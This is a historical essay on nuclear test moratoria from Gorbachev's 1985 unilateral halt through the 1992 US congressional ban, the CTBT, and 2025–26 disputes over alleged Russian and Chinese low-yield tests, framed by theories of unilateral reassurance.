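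Moscow had suggested a halt at least twice before Gorbachev declared one. In April the Soviet government answered an appeal from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group run by retired officers, by saying it was ready to stop testing on 6 August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, this caused confusion because the version from TASS, the Soviet news agency, seemed to promise a halt whatever the Americans did, while the message to the center made it depend on the other nuclear powers. On 10 June Gorbachev proposed a joint moratorium in a private letter to President Reagan. Secretary of State George Shultz commented in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter contained nothing "particularly new".

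Gorbachev wrote to Reagan again on 28 July, this time to say that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on its own. He announced the decision the next day through TASS and on national television. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing.

Gorbachev repeatedly extended the halt even though the United States kept testing. In January 1986 he added three months as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In March he said that after that extension expired, the Soviet Union would not test until the United States did. When the United States tested in April, Moscow said it was free to resume but did not test. On 14 May, in his first television address on the Chernobyl reactor accident, Gorbachev extended the halt to 6 August, and on 18 August he extended it to the end of the year. In December the Soviet government said it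 would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested in Nevada on 3 February, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) dates the end of the halt to 1986, when the last fixed term ran out.

Few leaders have followed Osgood's advice to persist without reciprocation as closely as Gorbachev did. But he kept attaching conditions and then waiving them, so by the summer of 1986 American officials had good reason to think that another test in Nevada would have no consequences for them.

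### The American decision to keep testing

The Reagan administration had decided against a test ban two and a half years before Gorbachev took power. In August 1982 Reagan signed the White House directive *U.S. Nuclear Testing Limitations Policy* (1982), in which he called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and ruled out concluding a comprehensive ban or even resuming negotiations on one. His officials doubted that they could detect Soviet cheating, but they also thought a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if it complied, a concern that better verification could not have resolved.

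Reagan reaffirmed the policy on 23 December 1985, more than four months into the Soviet halt, in National Security Decision Directive 203, the White House's *Nuclear Testing Limitation* (1985). He wrote that the United States would have to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter aggression. A White House statement from four days earlier, which the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces, kept a complete ban as a long-term objective but attached five conditions:

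- broad, deep and verifiable arms reductions
- substantially better means of verification
- more confidence-building measures
- a better balance of conventional forces
- a time when security depended less on nuclear deterrence

Together, Washington's conditions for a test ban came close to requiring the end of the cold war. Washington preferred both sides testing to neither testing, which game theorists call deadlock, and greater trust in Moscow could not have changed that preference.

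The state of the two weapons programmes helps to explain the American preference. In October 1981 Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber and announced plans to deploy the MX missile and put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. Soviet modernization had begun in the late 1970s and was slowing by 1985. Bidgood and Revill cite the arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, who found that Moscow started only one new strategic programme in the 1980s, an improved version of its SS-18 missile. A joint halt would have interrupted the American modernization midway, when the Soviet one was nearly finished. According to Nicholas Wheeler, the Americans saw the offer as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans".

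Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reports that he appeared willing to join a permanent ban once the United States could match the Soviet Union militarily. A White House spokesman then clarified that the president was not proposing anything new.

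Reagan's complaint had some basis. Soviet engineers carried out ten explosions in 1985, most of them in the two months before the halt. But 1985 was not an unusually busy year, since they had carried out 27 in 1984. They had not run out of things to test either, because after the moratorium ended they set off 23 devices in the last ten months of 1987, some of them for civil purposes such as mining.

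Missile defence gave Washington another reason to refuse. Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to find ways of shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. One proposed weapon would use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray beam, and its designers could develop it only through underground nuclear tests. On 28 December 1985, four days before the Soviet halt was due to expire, they tested such a device in Nevada under the name Goldstone. Time described the test in its report on the dispute.

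Some American officials suspected that Gorbachev had designed his moratorium to stop this work, and they were probably right in part. Bidgood and Revill point to a Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, which set out how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in directed-energy and space weapons. The offer could still have been sincere, since governments usually propose arms control to stop something the other side is building, and Gorbachev was offering to give up his own tests in return. But by September 1985 Reagan had written in his diary that he would not trade missile defence for a Soviet offer of weapons reductions, so a proposal that threatened missile defence had little chance.

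Officials also remembered that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, recalled that many of his colleagues were determined "never to be taken in again". They remembered the effect on their own laboratories as well. According to the State Department's Carter-era *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, the American weapons programme declined so much during the earlier moratorium that more than a year passed before it could hold a significant developmental test. A halt long enough to be useful might therefore leave the United States less able to respond if the halt broke down.

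The argument about cheating was weaker. As Time pointed out, seismographs outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions, and Washington could see that the Soviet test sites had gone quiet. US officials were still refusing to join after a year, when Gorbachev announced the August 1986 extension. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. This was close to the real objection, and Gorbachev's letters show that he understood it. He told Reagan in September 1985 that they both knew how much tests mattered for keeping existing weapons effective and developing new ones, and that this was why he wanted to end them.

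### Private letters and public announcements

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made it easier to dismiss. His private letter reached Washington only a day before the television broadcast. Officials called the move grandstanding, and Matlock later wrote that when the Soviets expected no agreement, they typically went public at the same time as they informed the other government.

In August Matlock and the State Department drafted a reply for Reagan, now in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence*. In the draft, Reagan says that he learned of the immediate announcement "with regret and some surprise", and that its timing and manner seemed better suited to propaganda than to serious negotiation. He also suggests that each leader name a representative to discuss testing in private. A covering memorandum, in the name of the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, explained that private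 talks might offer a way out of the stalemate over verification. Though Washington objected to Soviet publicity, it was also considering its own, and the memorandum added that the American public position would be stronger if Gorbachev refused the talks.

The complaint about secrecy and surprise also leaves out Gorbachev's letter of 10 June, which privately proposed a joint halt seven weeks before he announced his own. In a memorandum of 18 July, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, Matlock (1985) noted that Reagan had still not answered that letter or a second one from June. Gorbachev could reasonably have concluded that private diplomacy was not working.

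Still, first impressions lasted. According to talking points in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)*, Reagan was to complain at a meeting on 3 September that the Soviets seemed more interested in "playing propaganda games" than in negotiating. Bidgood and Revill think it mattered that Gorbachev had been in office only a few months and that most of the administration barely knew him. They conclude that rivals already need a fair amount of trust to read a unilateral gesture correctly, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create trust by making one. In this case, though, a more tactful announcement probably would not have changed the answer, because the 1982 policy gave Washington reasons to keep testing that had nothing to do with how Gorbachev presented the moratorium.

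### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan responded with his own offer. He had proposed in a September 1984 speech to the United Nations that Soviet and American experts visit each other's test sites, and Matlock's July memorandum shows that the State Department was already preparing an invitation to Soviet experts ten days before Gorbachev's second letter. When the letter arrived, officials hurried to send the invitation so they could present it "as a counter to the Soviet ploy". The State Department's document collection *July 1985–August 1985* includes a source note for a cable to the Moscow embassy marked for immediate attention at any hour.

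Reagan's deputy press secretary read out the American offer on the morning of 29 July, shortly before Gorbachev's announcement. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on Limiting Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Speakes, 1985) unconditionally invited a Soviet team to bring any instruments it needed to Nevada and measure the yield of an American test. Within about a day, each government had sent the other a private proposal, announced it to the press, and accused the other of playing to the public.

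The invitation addressed a different problem from the one Gorbachev had raised. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 sets the same limit for single explosions used for civil purposes such as excavation. Neither had entered into force, though both governments said they were observing the limit. Reagan's officials believed they could not measure Soviet yields from a distance accurately enough to enforce it. Observers with instruments near the explosion could have helped measure yields. But to verify a complete halt, a government needs to know only whether an explosion took place.

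TASS dismissed the invitation as an attempt to distract from American reluctance to limit testing. In his letter of 12 September, Gorbachev told Reagan that continued tests, even in front of observers, would be "nothing else but the same arms race". Moscow did not send a team. A late-1985 newspaper report in Papers Past (1985), a New Zealand archive, mentions the refusal and Reagan's explanation that the Americans needed to perform tests the Soviets had already done.

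In the short run the Soviets did better with public opinion. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described the administration's refusal as a propaganda problem that it had hoped would fade quickly. Instead, Moscow followed the moratorium with an offer to let international experts inspect two of its civilian reactors, which it had never done before. Osgood would have approved of this second step because it was in a different field and easy to check.

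### Inspection and the American stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev tried to answer the verification objection. On 5 December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle suspicions of cheating. Time reported that the offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban, and that aides called his reply conciliatory.

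Directive 203 shows how little Washington conceded in its reply. Reagan agreed to a meeting of experts from both sides and allowed his team to discuss the Soviet proposals as well as the American ones. But he instructed his officials to use the meeting to get the Soviets to agree to start on verification measures for the two unratified treaties, and to repeat the Nevada invitation. Gorbachev had offered inspection to make a complete halt possible, but Washington wanted to use it to regulate continued testing.

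The next Soviet step bypassed the American government. In July 1986 Gorbachev's scientific adviser Evgeny Velikhov arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov on verification at the time, calls this a dramatic demonstration of Soviet openness. American seismologists eventually ran three stations, each within about 200 kilometres of the site. Stations that close can detect much smaller explosions than stations on another continent. They also record high-frequency waves, which die out over long distances and can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

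For decades Soviet negotiators had treated foreign instruments near their military sites as a cover for spying, so this was a real change. The Americans' presence also gave sceptics more than a promise. But the project was a limited trial of a verification system. The stations belonged to a private group, and they had no Soviet tests to record in 1986 because the moratorium was still in force. After Soviet testing resumed, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project showed that Moscow would accept monitoring inside its territory when it was not testing, but it could not show how Soviet officials would treat inspectors who suspected them of a violation.

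### Pressure from Congress

The halt and the stations had more effect on Congress than on the White House. Forty-six senators, including twelve Republicans, wrote to Reagan in December 1985 urging him to resume test ban negotiations. In the House, Berkley Bedell, Jim Leach and Edward Markey had introduced a resolution calling for talks and for ratification of the two older treaties. *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985), a brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked it as a way to undermine Reagan before his first summit with Gorbachev. The House passed the resolution in February 1986 by 268 votes to 148, but it did not bind the president.

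In August 1986, a few weeks after the American scientists reached Kazakhstan, the House went further and voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for nearly all tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained and allowed monitoring on its territory. Had this become law, Congress would have forced the government to match most of the Soviet halt, which would have been full reciprocation. The Senate would not accept the provision. In October, just before Reagan left for Reykjavik, House Democrats dropped it in return for his promise to ask the Senate to consent to the two treaties. They did not want to appear to weaken the president at a summit, an argument the Heritage Foundation had made a year earlier.

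This movement predated the moratorium. The Bedell resolution dates from January 1985, before Gorbachev came to power, and the Senate had voted 77 to 22 for a similar measure in 1984. But the moratorium gave members of Congress a Soviet halt to propose matching, and the seismic stations weakened the objection that a halt could not be verified. Eisenhower had agreed to stop testing in 1958 largely because he feared isolation in world opinion. Reagan faced comparable pressure, mostly at home, but he had stronger reasons to keep testing and conceded only a promise to seek ratification.

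### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear testing. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations before the end of the year, starting with verification of the older treaties. Teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and that summer the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured the yield of a nuclear explosion on the other's territory.

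The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. For the method the Americans preferred, engineers ran a cable down a hole close to the device and estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Both sides also took seismic measurements, so they could compare the two methods. The results helped them write new verification rules, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in June 1990. Both treaties entered into force that December, more than fourteen years after the second was signed.

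Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving discussion of testing limits and laying the groundwork for these steps, although they stress that the results came late and indirectly. This is plausible, since the expert meetings began while the moratorium was still in force and the bargain in Congress tied Reagan to the treaties. But the two governments eventually followed a course much closer to the American proposal of 1985 than to the Soviet one. They exchanged visits and measured yields, as Reagan had suggested, while both continued to test. In effect, Moscow accepted the Nevada invitation three years late, after it had ended its own moratorium.

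The United States took no comparable step while Gorbachev's moratorium lasted, and its military still did not support tighter limits afterwards. In the Department of Defense's *Review of Nuclear Testing Policy*, a memorandum of May 1989, the secretary of defence reported the Joint Chiefs' view that no one had yet identified a restriction below 150 kilotons consistent with national security. The halt Gorbachev declared in October 1991, in much better political conditions, had a different result.

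### Collins's argument and the larger concessions

The political scientist Alan Collins made the best-known case that the halt worked anyway, in *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War* (1998). He argued that Osgood's theory explains Gorbachev's wider policy, in which the moratorium was an early step. In a passage quoted by Bidgood and Revill, Collins wrote that Soviet persistence in the face of American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". In their study of the great powers, Goldstein and Freeman concluded more narrowly that the initiative made the Soviet Union look more peaceful to the American public and allied governments, but to only a few officials in the Reagan administration.

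Gorbachev's policy looks a good deal like GRIT. He announced his steps beforehand, invited the Americans to join, and carried on when they did not. He also acted in several fields. During the moratorium he offered inspection and agreed to open civilian reactors, and later he made concessions on missiles and conventional forces. These other steps partly made up for the lack of variety in a test halt that he kept extending.

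However, several of Gorbachev's later steps were far greater concessions and came much closer in time to the American change of attitude. In 1986 Moscow accepted the principle, proposed by Reagan in 1981, that the two countries should remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and it agreed to intrusive verification. On 28 February 1987, two days after Soviet testing resumed, Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement on these missiles depend on limits to missile defence. That removed the main obstacle to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which he and Reagan signed in December. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States about 850. In 1988 Gorbachev began to withdraw from Afghanistan and announced a cut of half a million troops.

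In Kydd's model of reassurance, trustworthy states differ from exploiters in what they are willing to give up. He attributes the growth of trust at the end of the cold war mainly to the Soviet Union giving up missiles and troops. A Soviet government that still hoped to dominate Europe would have found that hard, but it could have stopped testing for a year and a half without giving up any weapon it had. The missile treaty is therefore much better evidence of Soviet intentions than the test moratorium. Reagan's behaviour fits this view. In Moscow at the end of May 1988, with the treaty signed and Soviet troops leaving Afghanistan, he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era.

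The reaction to Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 complicates both accounts. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) contains documents showing a sharp split in Washington. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, described the plan as largely propaganda. Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000 to get rid of nuclear weapons, and wrote in his diary that the administration should say it shared the goal and work out the details. He thought that if the plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves.

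Reagan was therefore ready to take a Soviet proposal seriously before Moscow had made its largest concessions. He had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while a test ban threatened programmes he valued, and this explains his response more simply than five months of Soviet restraint on testing does. He rejected the moratorium in December and welcomed the abolition plan in January, and his opinion of Gorbachev cannot have changed much in between. The historian James Graham Wilson, in War on the Rocks, attributes the 1987 missile treaty to Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his adviser Paul Nitze, and Gorbachev's desire to reduce or even eliminate nuclear weapons.

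Gorbachev's concessions also fit GRIT poorly in one respect. Osgood reserved larger steps for a rival that responded, but Gorbachev got no response on testing and then offered more in other fields. If those larger offers finally persuaded Reagan, the case supports Kydd more than Osgood, since the size of the sacrifice mattered more than patient repetition of a smaller one. Collins could fairly reply that nobody would have believed the later steps so quickly without the earlier ones, and the evidence does not exclude this. The strongest support for it would be documents in which Reagan or Shultz cited the test halt as a reason for trusting Gorbachev, but the record of their refusals suggests that the halt did not persuade them.

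### What the halt cost at home

Gorbachev had more freedom to make unilateral gestures than most Soviet leaders. He had replaced experienced foreign policy officials with people closer to his views, including his new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. He also gave a larger role in arms control to a commission that brought together the party, the military, the KGB, the foreign ministry and the weapons industry. These changes let him continue the moratorium without an American concession.

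The extensions nevertheless caused some unease. An American government analysis of 20 August 1986, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder on Gorbachev's speeches, lists signs of it. In his television address two days earlier, Gorbachev said the decision to stop testing had been hard, and mentioned the "justified" alarm of citizens who wrote to him about the risk of stopping while the Americans continued. He assured them that the leadership knew whom it was dealing with and regarded Soviet security as sacred. He had offered similar reassurance in a televised speech in March.

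The day after the August speech, the party leadership summoned senior officials from the media and public organisations to tell them how to present the extension. The leaders who attended dealt mainly with domestic affairs, and the published list included neither of the two party secretaries most involved in relations with the West. The analysts took this as evidence that the leadership was worried about opinion at home and that the decision might have been controversial.

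Soviet officials were unusually frank about the moratorium's military disadvantages. General Nikolai Chervov, who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, told Hungarian radio in June that a side that stopped testing fell significantly behind one that kept gathering data, although he thought the political benefits outweighed this. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, told a Prague newspaper in August that the halt weakened Soviet defence to some extent. The commentator Aleksandr Bovin said on Soviet television that he was not very sure "our military comrades are happy about it".

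Some of this was probably meant for a foreign audience. Chervov and Zagladin were both speaking to foreign media, and a government that wants credit for a sacrifice has good reason to emphasise how much it hurts. Bovin's remark and the meeting of media officials are better evidence because they were directed at a Soviet audience. Even so, the analysts inferred private disagreement from public statements and did not identify anyone who tried to overrule Gorbachev. He remained strong enough to make much larger concessions over the next two years.

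The 23 Soviet explosions in the rest of 1987 suggest that the lost tests mattered too. But in August 1986 the American analysts judged that the Soviet leadership still saw more political benefit than military risk in not testing. By December the leadership had decided to resume testing after the next American test.

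## The test moratoria of the 1990s and their survival to 2026

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing for a second time on 5 October 1991. No other nuclear power had joined his first moratorium in 1985, but France and the United States both stopped testing within a year of the second. None of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers has acknowledged carrying out a test since the end of July 1996.

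| State | Last acknowledged test | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (later Russia) | 24 October 1990 | Moratorium from October 1991 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | Loss of the American test site |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Act of Congress |
| France | 27 January 1996 | Moratorium from April 1992, then a final series |
| China | 29 July 1996 | Moratorium from the following day |

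### The closing of the Kazakh test site

Moscow gave up much less in its second halt than in its first. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where Soviet engineers carried out most of their tests. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019) recounts how public anger forced the site to close. Testing moved to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but in the face of international protests the engineers carried out only one more test there, in October 1990. By the time Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year and had lost its main site.

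Gorbachev announced the halt in a reply to President Bush, who had just ordered most American short-range nuclear weapons home. He was in a sense responding to American restraint, though of a different kind. But the Kazakh protests explain the absence of Soviet tests better than diplomacy does. By Kydd's standard, the halt was almost no evidence of good intentions, because a government with nowhere convenient to test gives up little by promising not to.

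The 1991 halt nevertheless drew a response, although the earlier 19-month halt, which involved real sacrifice, had not. The most likely reason is that the cold war was ending. Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, continued the halt and again asked the United States to join. By then Americans had far better evidence about Moscow's intentions than a test moratorium could give them.

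### France and the American Congress

On 8 April 1992 the new French prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, announced that France would suspend its tests in the Pacific for the rest of the year. President François Mitterrand invited the other nuclear powers to do the same and made any extension depend on their response. France gave up more than the Soviet Union had, because it had been testing several times a year and was still developing a new submarine warhead. The timing also suited the governing Socialists, who had done badly in regional elections less than three weeks earlier. Two green parties had together won about one vote in seven. The Soviet halt made the French one easier to defend, but France had tested throughout the earlier Soviet halt of 1985–87, so Soviet restraint alone can't explain the change.

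The Bush administration did not want to follow either of them. In 1991 it announced several more years of underground tests (Cortright 2025, *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*). Congress therefore stopped tests that would otherwise have gone ahead, an effect that is rarely so clear with other moratoria.

On 4 June 1992 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* summarises the amendment, which allowed testing to resume if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested. China had set off a very large underground explosion two weeks before the vote, but the sponsors were responding to Russia and attached no condition about China.

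The Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month pause in testing and a permanent end to it after 1996. Supporters attached the measure to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator the government was building in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush attacked the restriction and threatened a veto, but signed the bill on 2 October.

Von Hippel describes the law as a response to the Soviet and Russian halt. Cortright gives more credit to American campaigners, who collected over a million signatures for a joint moratorium in 1985 and brought thousands of protesters to the Nevada test site. Mike Kopetski, who led the effort in the House in 1992, had taken part in those protests. The campaign explains why Congress had a bill and experienced sponsors. But in 1986, 1987 and 1988 the House had voted to cut off money for most tests, and the Senate had refused each time. Russia's halt and the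 collapse of the Soviet Union probably changed the result, but they came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) restricted U.S. underground nuclear testing in three stages. It banned tests before 1 July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 by the end of September 1996, mainly to check new safety features, but only after the president had sent Congress a plan and waited 90 days. After that date it banned tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". The law also required a schedule for reopening testing talks with Russia and a plan for a worldwide ban by the same deadline.

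The first nine months were unconditional, roughly as Osgood would have advised. The permanent ban used conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator specifies what the other side must do. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, reviewed Soviet and American restraint since the 1950s and concluded that conditional reciprocity had worked better than either GRIT or tit-for-tat. They thought this was partly because officials hesitate to go first when they are very unsure how the other side will respond. A weakness of the American law was that any country, even one that had never agreed to stop testing, could end the ban by testing.

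Yeltsin responded within weeks by extending the Russian halt to July 1993, when the American pause was due to end. Britain tested its warheads in Nevada, so the American law stopped British tests too, whatever the British government preferred.

### Paying the laboratories not to test

When Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, the law still allowed 15 tests. The weapons laboratories asked for all of them: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, surprised her staff by refusing to approve them until she had heard more.

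Von Hippel was one of four outside advisers at the meeting she called that spring. He and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted that the tests were technically necessary. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it. The laboratories also seemed to have no specific worry about the reliability of any existing warhead. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, favoured testing because he thought the Senate would not accept a test ban treaty without the laboratory directors' support, and that winning their support required the tests.

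The laboratories eventually accepted an end to testing in exchange for funding. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of the Sandia laboratory, told O'Leary that they could agree with her if she gave them as much money for not testing as they had received for testing. The result was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, whose scientists simulate warhead implosions on computers and check the simulations against laboratory experiments. Some of these experiments compress plutonium with chemical explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

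Stewardship largely resolved Kennedy's 1962 worry about keeping good scientists during a halt by giving them other work. The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, and Livermore got a laser facility that eventually cost $3.5 billion. By 2019 the weapons budget, adjusted for inflation, was well above its cold war level, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel does not attribute the whole increase to stewardship. Still, the United States did not save money by giving up tests, and its weapons designers had much less reason to campaign to resume them.

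The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary, but Clinton sided with her. In a radio address on 3 July he said that existing warheads were safe and reliable, and that further tests would undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. He added that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. He was responding to the Russian and French halts in that he wanted them to continue. Confidence that computers could replace most of what tests provided made his decision much easier.

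### China's tests and France's last series

China tested on 5 October 1993, three months after Clinton's warning. American satellites had detected the preparations, and von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, wrote to the president's science adviser urging restraint. He argued that if the United States resumed testing, Russia would too, as would Britain with American permission, and that this would damage the effort to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. Clinton ordered preparations for possible tests in 1994 but then extended the moratorium. Von Hippel counts eight Chinese tests from October 1993 to July 1996.

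The law was part of the reason Clinton did not resume testing. Until the end of September 1996 it contained no exception for foreign tests, so he could not order a test simply because China had tested. He would have had to submit a plan to a Congress that had just voted to stop testing, and justify each test mainly on grounds of safety.

China's tests also did little to change the military balance. China has carried out 45 tests, while the United States has carried out more than a thousand. A few more explosions might help Chinese designers make a smaller warhead, but they could not threaten the American lead. A Russian test would have been much harder to ignore, because Congress had acted in response to Russia's restraint. Russia did not test, and Washington's arrangement with it, the one that mattered most to Washington, survived.

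In June 1995 Jacques Chirac, who had just succeeded Mitterrand, announced that France would resume testing, conduct up to eight tests, and then sign a complete ban. French engineers wanted to approve the new submarine warhead and collect data for their own computer simulations. The decision led to boycotts of French goods and strong protests from Australia, New Zealand and Japan. France stopped in January 1996 after six tests and later dismantled its Pacific test site.

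The approaching treaty encouraged France and China to test, much as the coming halt had set off a rush of tests in the autumn of 1958. But it also made their tests easier to tolerate, because both governments had said they would stop once there was a treaty, and their rivals could treat these tests as the last. An open-ended French or Chinese series would probably have put much more pressure on Clinton and Yeltsin to resume testing.

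### A treaty that never entered into force

Governments negotiated the CTBT in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The five recognised nuclear powers understand this to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. India blocked agreement in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it. India objected strongly to this rule, which gave every country on the list, including India, a veto. Because the treaty is not in force, it turned the separate halts into a common rule without making them fully binding. Its monitoring network has operated provisionally ever since, but short-notice inspections of suspicious sites cannot take place.

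India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. Neither had signed the treaty or joined the earlier halts. Pakistan's response was a harmful form of reciprocity, since it might well have held back if India had. Both countries then declared their own moratoria, which they have kept.

On a plain reading, the Indian tests also ended the American legal ban, because a foreign state had now tested after September 1996. The United States did not resume testing. Since 1998, its halt has therefore depended on the judgment of successive presidents and the difficulty of getting Congress to fund tests. The old condition is still law. The U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), a bill introduced after Trump's announcement, would require Congress to approve any resumption and would count only foreign tests conducted after it became law.

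The Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999, with 50 of the 54 Republicans voting against it. Opponents doubted that the laboratories could maintain warheads without testing and that monitors could detect cheating. Some also believed that the United States would obey the treaty while other countries broke it. The National Academy of Sciences later concluded in a study that the treaty's limits on other countries' weapons were worth far more than anything a country could learn from very small secret tests.

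North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments responded with sanctions and condemnation, and no other nuclear power tested in response. They could show this restraint because a North Korean test, however alarming, did not show that the United States, Russia or China was about to leave the moratorium. Under the US rule, any foreign test would release the United States from its moratorium, but it did not resume testing after any of North Korea's.

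### Russia copies the American position

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said Russia was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. He said Russia would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal raised the number of ratifications still needed for the treaty to enter into force from eight to nine, but Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations.

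This was an unusual form of tit-for-tat. Putin copied an American legal position that was 24 years old, when the war in Ukraine had already destroyed most cooperation between the two governments. The move makes little sense as a response to a new American act. He more likely wanted to remind the West that Russia could resume testing, without suffering the diplomatic damage of actually testing.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, not the Department of War. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. He then said in a television interview that other countries were testing and the United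 States would too. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time".

Putin replied within a week that Russia would test if the United States did. His promise may deter an American test, but it also means that one would lead to at least one Russian test. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test as well, and to use the opportunity to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has the most test data and some of the best simulations, so it has a selfish reason to prefer that nobody test. This probably helps explain why the moratorium has lasted so long. Because of that lead, Russian and Chinese designers may gain more than American ones if the moratorium ends.

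The United States could not have resumed testing quickly. Cortright estimates that the Nevada site would need 18 months or more of preparation. That delay gives opponents of testing time to organise, but a rival would see the work and could start preparing too.

### Accusations about very small explosions

Trump's phrase assumes that other countries are already testing. American officials have made this claim about Russia since 2019, when the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had carried out tests that created nuclear yield. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* notes that this departed sharply from earlier assessments. In December 2015, a senior State Department official had told Congress that only North Korea had conducted such tests this century.

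When the State Department repeated the accusation in 2020, it said that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield, but that it did not know "how many, if any" of those in 2019 had been self-sustaining (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). Only self-sustaining reactions would break the treaty as the nuclear powers understand it. The physical difference is too small for a distant seismograph to detect. The tiny experiments that Eisenhower secretly approved raised much the same problem during the first moratorium.

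On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under-secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or firing inside a large cavity. China called the claim groundless and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume testing.

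The seismic evidence for the American claim of a Chinese nuclear test is inconclusive. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty organisation's network detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found that the compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which could fit an explosion. But an earthquake recorded by only one good station can show the same pattern, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

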